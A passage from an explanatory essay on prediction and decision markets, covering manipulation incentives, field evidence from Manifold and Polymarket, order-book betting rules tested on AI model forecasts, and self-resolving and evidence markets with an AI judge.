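The signal works only if there is an amount of money that a company with evidence of a bad season would give up to send it and a company without that evidence would not. Whether such an amount exists depends on the outside payoff and on how the traders' information relates to the event. Even if it exists, there are also equilibria in which the company makes the same move whatever it knows, so the other trader learns nothing. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural, but they can't show that real traders would settle on one.

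The problem is worse when other traders don't know whether a trader has an outside interest. Suppose the first trader could be either a vaccine maker or someone with no stake in the decision. A trader with no stake and a severe clue moves the price to 80 cents, because that is her best single trade and she has no reason to pay extra to prove her honesty. A vaccine maker with a mild clue will copy her if the deception is worth more than $83.18. The second trader can't tell the two apart, and Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium reveals all the information when the possible interest is large enough. A sponsor therefore has good reason to make traders disclose what they stand to gain.

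### Markets that choose an action

Decision markets can give traders a reason to lie even if they don't care which action wins. Hanson originally proposed running a separate market for each action and canceling the trades in every market except the one for the chosen action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates the problem with an example in which a manager chooses between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B.

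If the trader is honest, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because she had nothing to add to B's forecast. If she instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The market for B is then cancelled, so she loses nothing by lying, and with *b* = 100 she expects to earn $2.16 for improving A's forecast.

To fix this, the manager chooses an action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each trader's score by the chance of the action chosen. If that action had a 5% chance, the manager multiplies the score by 20. On average, a 5% chance of receiving 20 times the score is worth the same as receiving the score for certain. Each trader then expects to earn what she would if the manager could observe the result of every action, so she gains nothing by steering the choice.

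Chen and colleagues prove that some randomness in choosing the action is unavoidable. If an action has no chance of being chosen, a trader's expected payment can't depend on what she believes about it, so no payment formula can make honesty about it strictly better than lying.

Reducing the chance of a bad choice raises the sponsor's maximum possible loss. With *b* = 100, the maximum loss in a yes-or-no market is usually $69.31, but it rises to $1,386 if the manager picks an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen, and to $6,931 if the action had a 1% chance. Lowering *b* reduces the maximum loss, but also the reward for every improvement to a forecast.

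A more serious objection is that the manager must sometimes hire the developer whom the market has just shown to be worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) accepts that the method helps a decision maker understand a choice but doesn't always leave them free to act on that understanding. The commitment is also hard to believe, because the manager will be tempted to ignore the random draw once the forecasts are in. Traders who expect this have the same reason to lie as before. The method is easier to defend when little depends on any single choice. For example, the project that used market prices to choose which online experiments to repeat left two of its choices to chance.

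The 2014 paper's alternative is to pay one expert to recommend an action. Suppose a company is choosing between solar power, with a two-thirds chance of a profit, and wind power, with a 40% chance. If it pays the expert $100 when the chosen investment is profitable, she expects $66.67 for recommending solar and $40 for recommending wind. The company can always follow her advice, so it never has to choose at random. Chen and colleagues show that suitable payments exist for a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. But the company gets only a recommendation, not a probability for each action, and it loses the market's ability to combine what several people know.

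### Experiments and live markets

The theory assumes that traders know how everyone's information is related and reason correctly about it. Lian Jian and Rahul Sami tested this in laboratory markets that used a market scoring rule, giving some groups overlapping information and others complementary information. Gao and colleagues report that traders behaved as predicted when they took turns in an order that everyone knew in advance. Most real markets let people trade whenever they like, so the result gives only limited support for applying the predictions to them.

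Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the effect of outside interests in a laboratory market without a market maker. Half of the traders received a bonus that rose with the median trading price. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others allowed for this by accepting trades at lower prices, and the forecasts were as accurate as without the bonus. Chen and colleagues note that traders knew there were manipulators but not who they were, and that the bonus depended on prices throughout trading, not just on the last one. The result shows that traders can correct for a bias they expect, but the experiment didn't test whether they can do so when they are unsure any bias exists.

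People who use the forecast may also overreact to the risk of manipulation. In a laboratory study, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers using market prices to make decisions relied on them too little when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

The largest field experiment found that small distortions can last for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. No bet cost more than about $2. They then compared the average price in the two groups that received bets:

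| Time after the bet | Gap between the two groups | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After two months, the average bet was still distorting the price by nearly 3 points. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Prices on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, recovered by 47% in a week, compared with 23% for other questions, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). A follow-up in 110 markets, using a currency exchangeable for dollars, again found that prices recovered only partly in the first week.

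These results could have occurred even if no traders were fooled. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs reversed only about 40% of a push, because they disliked risk and had limited money. Traders who learned from the price reversed even less. The average market in the experiment had only 27 traders when the bet arrived, so the findings apply best to small markets. These markets also most need an automated market maker. A sponsor can protect such a market by attracting more traders and giving them another source of estimates.

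A proper scoring rule doesn't protect against a trader who changes the outcome, since her forecast is then correct. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this on Polymarket, a large exchange that uses an order book. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push its price above where it started.

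After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds, which is when a small price change is most likely to decide the result. Part of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, as expected if the traders had no new information.

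Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. When the late orders went against a side with a market probability of at least 90%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. They selected these accounts by their profits, so the figures can't prove what any one trader intended.

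A change in the rules provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, after press coverage of the first version of the paper, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late surge largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than in normal windows. Using the same rule for identifying accounts, Dai and colleagues found 921 that had made $7.4 million in suspect windows in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, these accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely, since the team had selected the accounts for their high profits, but chance alone would hardly explain such a large fall together with the change in trading. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of the problem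 even under the old settlement rule, with late order flow rising by about 7%.

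## Choosing a mechanism for forecasts about AI and by AI

Anyone who wants a forecast about AI can put the question on a public forecasting site. Four of the best known use three different mechanisms:

| Site | Mechanism | A question about AI it has carried |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Order book | Which company will have the top-ranked language model on a public leaderboard at the end of the month? |
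| Manifold | Automated market maker | Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? |
| Metaculus | Scored forecasts, with no trading | When will the first general AI system be devised, tested and publicly announced? |

Only Manifold runs the kind of market that Chen's work on market makers describes. On a question that opens at 50%, its market maker holds a pool of *y* yes contracts and *n* no contracts and keeps *y* × *n* constant. Suppose the pool starts with 100 of each and a trader spends 10 units of Manifold's currency on yes. The market maker turns the 10 units into 10 contracts of each kind, bringing the pool to 110 of each. It then gives the trader 19.09 yes contracts, which returns the product to 10,000 and raises the price of yes to 54.8%. If a question opens at another probability π, the market maker keeps *y*^π × *n*^(1−π) constant instead.

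Manifold's constant-product rule is equivalent to a cost function. The pool is worth *y* if the answer is yes and *n* if it is no, so keeping the product constant also keeps the average logarithm of wealth constant. Manifold's market maker is therefore the same as Chen and Pennock's dealer with logarithmic utility, and it can lose at most the 100 units it started with. Chen's theory explains the design, but the design may not have come from it, since the constant-product formula is better known from cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap.

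Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them with a logarithmic rule, one of the proper scoring rules that statisticians worked out in the 1950s, so it doesn't need a market maker. Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another through an order book, so the guarantees about bounded loss don't apply to them either. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later dropped it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of an order book for a large exchange: the exchange doesn't have to subsidise thousands of markets, traders can adjust their offers when news arrives, and American derivatives rules assume an order book.

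### Accuracy and profit on an order book

With an automated market maker, an honest forecaster trades until the price equals her belief, and her expected profit is the improvement in the score. On an order book, the cost of moving the price depends on the offers other people have left, so she must decide for herself how much to bet.

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, show that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still expect to lose money, even with no fees and as many contracts as she wants at the quoted price. Their example has three outcomes, which could be three companies competing for the top of a leaderboard:

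| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly less so by the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared errors. Her squared distances from the true chances add up to 0.92, and the market's add up to 0.98. Suppose she bets $100 using the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible when the bettor's probabilities are right. She puts $64 on A, $32 on B and $4 on C, which buys 80, 320 and 40 contracts. Together they pay $72 on average, so she loses $28 on average.

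Gu and colleagues propose a rule that matches the bet to the score. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys contracts on each outcome in proportion to her forecast minus the price, and bets against the outcome if the difference is negative. With $100, she would buy about 148 contracts against A, 204 for B and 56 against C, for an expected profit of $65. The Kelly bet goes wrong because it depends on the ratio of forecast to price. Her forecast is 80% of the market price for A but only 40% for C, so the Kelly bet favours A over C. In percentage points, she thinks A is overpriced by 16 and C by only 6, so the Brier bet favours C over A.

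In general, let *p* be the forecast, *q* the price, and G(*p*) the expected score of someone who reports a true belief *p*. The rule is to buy ∇G(*p*) − ∇G(*q*) contracts, where ∇G is the list of slopes of G. Gu and colleagues prove that the expected profit is then

(forecast's score − market's score) + divergence between forecast and price − cost of moving the price.

For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between *p* and *q*. If the divergence is at least the cost of moving the price, the forecaster expects a profit whenever she is more accurate than the market. They also prove that essentially no other betting rule guarantees this. With an automated market maker based on the same score, the last two terms cancel, leaving only the improvement in score, which is the familiar result for market scoring rules.

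"More accurate" here depends on the score. The forecaster in the example does worse than the market by the logarithmic score, because she gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. The logarithmic version of the rule would also lose money. A less accurate forecaster can still make a profit. If the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and her forecast is 90%, buying yes makes money on average, even though the market price is closer to the true chance. A trader's profits on an order book are therefore weak evidence of how good her probabilities are.

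Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated the bets at the quoted buying and selling prices and assumed that no bet moved the price. Most of the models lost money. Results for four of the stronger ones, using the Brier version of the rule, were as follows, in percent of the money bet:

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement with the market | Total return |
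|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

For the top three, the rule's returns were 16 to 48 percentage points higher than those of four simpler ways of betting on the same forecasts, such as betting everything on the largest disagreements. GPT-5.5 made money even though it was less accurate than the market.

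The team also had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%, but without its three best and three worst trades the return was 24%. The trial shows that the method can make a profit despite real fees and gaps between buying and selling prices, but it can't show how much of the gain was luck or how bets large enough to move the price would perform.

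A sponsor who wants to know which AI system forecasts best should therefore score the forecasts directly, as Metaculus does.

### When nobody can check the answer

Scoring a forecast or settling a contract requires a known outcome. A leaderboard provides one for "which model is best?" by replacing it with a narrower question, which model ranks first. Other questions, such as how much a safety rule reduced the harm from AI, have no such substitute because nobody sees what would have happened without the rule.

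Paying forecasters after the outcome creates a different problem for questions about catastrophe. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that an expert who is paid only after a possible disaster has reason to report a probability of zero, because the money matters to her only if the disaster doesn't happen. Manifold's question about human extinction has the same problem, because people who bet on yes couldn't use their winnings if they were right.

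If the sponsor can check even a few answers, ordinary scoring still works. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still gives forecasters an incentive to be honest when there is only some chance that their answers will be checked, so forecasters on ten studies will be honest if one of the studies might be replicated. This is the simplest solution for large replication projects, and a sponsor should rule it out before trying anything more elaborate.

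Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for cases in which no check is possible. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and make one forecast each. After every forecast, the market ends with a small probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the answer. If it gives outcome *i* the probability *r*ᵢ, a trader who changed the forecast from *q* to *q′* receives

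*b* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ ln(*q′*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability in the final forecast. In the earlier LMSR example, moving the forecast from 50% to 80% gained $47.00 or lost $91.63. If that market ends at 90%, the same move earns 0.9 × 47.00 − 0.1 × 91.63 = $33.14. The sponsor can also run the scheme with contracts, and a yes contract then pays 90 cents.

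The last *k* traders get a flat fee because too few traders follow them to test their forecasts fairly. Since the market ends at random, traders don't know whether they will be among the last *k*. If *k* = 9 and the market has a 1 in 29 chance of ending after each forecast, it will have 29 traders on average, and any given trader has a 73% chance of being paid based on her forecast. If everyone knew when the market would end, the last traders would have nothing to gain from forecasting carefully, and the final forecast, which determines the earlier traders' payments, could be useless.

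### Why a later trader can stand in for the truth

Suppose Alice has one of the 80% clues from the earlier example, pointing to yes, and reports 80%. A later trader with another such clue will move the forecast to 94% if it also points to yes, or back to 50% if it points to no. Alice expects the forecast to average 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, which is her own belief. This holds however much the later trader knows, as long as he sees Alice's honest report and believes it. Scoring her against the final forecast therefore gives her the same score, on average, as scoring her against the actual outcome.

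Alice can profit from a false report because she can influence the forecast that decides her payment. Suppose her clue points to no, but she reports 80% anyway. If the final trader has no information of his own, he repeats her 80%, and with *b* = 100 she earns $19.27, the same amount she would have earned by reporting honestly. With one further clue, the false report instead gives her an expected loss of $2.74.

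In other cases a trader can earn more by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a trader's signal leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. With the 49% signal, an honest report earns about two cents at *b* = 100, while pretending to have the 99% signal earns about $64, because the next trader believes the false report and makes a confident forecast that agrees with it. Their solution is to ensure that the final trader has seen enough independent information that one false report makes little difference.

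They prove how many further independent signals are enough to make honesty strictly best. When clues are right 80% of the time and the prior odds are even, their bound is nine for a trader paid simply for agreeing with a later one, and six for the market version, which pays for improving on the previous forecast. A sponsor may also want to limit how far a false report can shift the liar's own expectation of the final forecast. With *k* further signals, that shift is at most 0.9375 × 0.8^*k*, which drops below one percentage point at *k* = 21. These bounds are cautious, as the calculation for Alice shows, but the number of signals they require grows quickly as clues become less reliable. If clues are right only 60% of the time, guaranteeing a shift below one point takes 149 further traders, more than an obscure question is likely to attract.

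The proofs assume that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior and know this about one another. Each signal must be neither too weak nor too strong, and the signals must be independent given the true answer. This independence also makes honesty an equilibrium in an ordinary market. Srinivasan and colleagues leave out the effort and expense of finding information. That is a serious omission for hard questions, where forecasters may all read the same few sources.

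Even when these conditions hold, honesty is only one equilibrium. In another, everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know. The design makes this outcome unattractive, because a trader who doesn't change the forecast earns nothing, but can't rule it out.

Lehmann raises a broader objection to a related design by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in which a contract pays the closing price of a market that stops at random. Lehmann considers such a contract a bubble because nothing outside the market gives it a value. The objection applies less strongly to Srinivasan and colleagues' market, since they prove that honesty is an equilibrium there. But their proof assumes that traders interpret their information correctly. If all the traders make the same mistake, the final forecast will contain it, and the market will reward them for it.

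Experiments on related schemes have had mixed results. Lehmann describes four:

- Ahlstrom-Vij had people estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. Few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have realised that the two markets differed.
- Christian Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using 78 people. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions.
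- Ezra Karger and colleagues paid some of their 1,284 participants for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. These participants were more accurate than people with no incentive and about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes.
- In an experiment that Chen helped to run, players who earned money for matching one another's reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones. Players on a fixed wage were more truthful.

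Karger's result most strongly supports the idea that a better-informed forecaster can replace the truth. However, the superforecasters were themselves scored against real outcomes, so the payments still depended on facts. Chen's experiment favoured the fixed wage because repeated play made cheating easy and honest reporting took no effort. None of the four studies tested the mechanism proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who call such tests the most important next step.

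### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

A self-resolving market produces a number but no reasons for it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where traders can submit evidence along with their forecasts, and the evidence can also settle the question. The team includes Chen and two people at the company Gensyn AI. Their main example is a market on which language model is better at a task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that answers it correctly.

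The market closes once it has collected a set number of test questions, K. Each model's score θ is the share it answered correctly. The market then draws the winner at random, with each model's probability of winning proportional to exp(θ/τ), where the sponsor chooses τ. If two models score 70% and 60%, the better one wins 73% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 52.5% of the time with τ = 1.

The lottery limits how much a trader can gain by holding back inconvenient questions. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding evidence changes a trader's probabilities by at most *m*/(τK), summed over all the models, where *m* is the number of questions she holds. With two models, K = 1,000 and *m* = 50, she can shift each probability by at most 2.5 percentage points if τ = 1, or 25 points if τ = 0.1.

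This protection makes the price less useful. With τ = 1, a model that answered every question correctly against a rival that answered none would win only 73% of the time, so an informed price would never exceed that. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the scores. In that case the main product is the collection of test questions, and the betting mostly pays for it.

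Traders earn money for evidence through the liquidity parameter *b*, which falls as the quality of the evidence rises. A trader who moves the forecast from *q* to *q′* and lowers *b* to *b′* receives *b′* ln *q′* − *b* ln *q*, where *q* and *q′* are the old and new probabilities of the outcome that occurs. If she leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and her evidence lowers *b* from 100 to 90, she receives 10 ln 2 = $6.93 whatever the outcome. At a forecast of 95%, the same evidence would earn $1.99 on average, so the market pays most for evidence when the forecast is least certain.

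In the version with contracts, lowering *b* pushes prices towards the extremes, because they depend on the number of contracts divided by *b*. If yes costs 80 cents and new evidence lowers *b* from 100 to 90, the price jumps to 82 cents before anyone trades, even if the evidence favours no. Someone then has to trade to correct it.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the sponsor can lose no more than the starting value of *b* times ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. A trader does best by reporting her true belief and all her evidence if an outside event settles the question. If the evidence settles it, she may gain by withholding some, but the sponsor can make that gain as small as desired by raising τ. The proofs consider one visit to the market at a time, so a trader who returns may still have reasons to wait or bluff. They also assume that evidence is free to collect.

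Most importantly, the proofs cover withheld evidence but not false evidence. An AI judge, a language model, accepts or rejects each submission to keep out wrong, irrelevant or duplicate questions. Traders can bid money for the right to challenge a decision, and they lose that money if the judge reads their argument and upholds the decision. When an outside event will settle the question, the judge instead measures the quality of evidence by how much it changes the judge's own forecast.

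Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors. In a contest between language models, the sponsor would also need a judge that is not closely related to any contestant. Their suggested measure of a question's quality divides the number of models that fail the question by the number that get it right. With five models, a question that only one can answer earns 4 points and a question that all can answer earns none. This rewards questions that separate the models, but those questions may not resemble the work the sponsor wants done.

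Hossain and colleagues report no trial with human traders. They also leave open how to run an evidence market on an order book, a question Kalshi or Polymarket would need to answer before adopting one.
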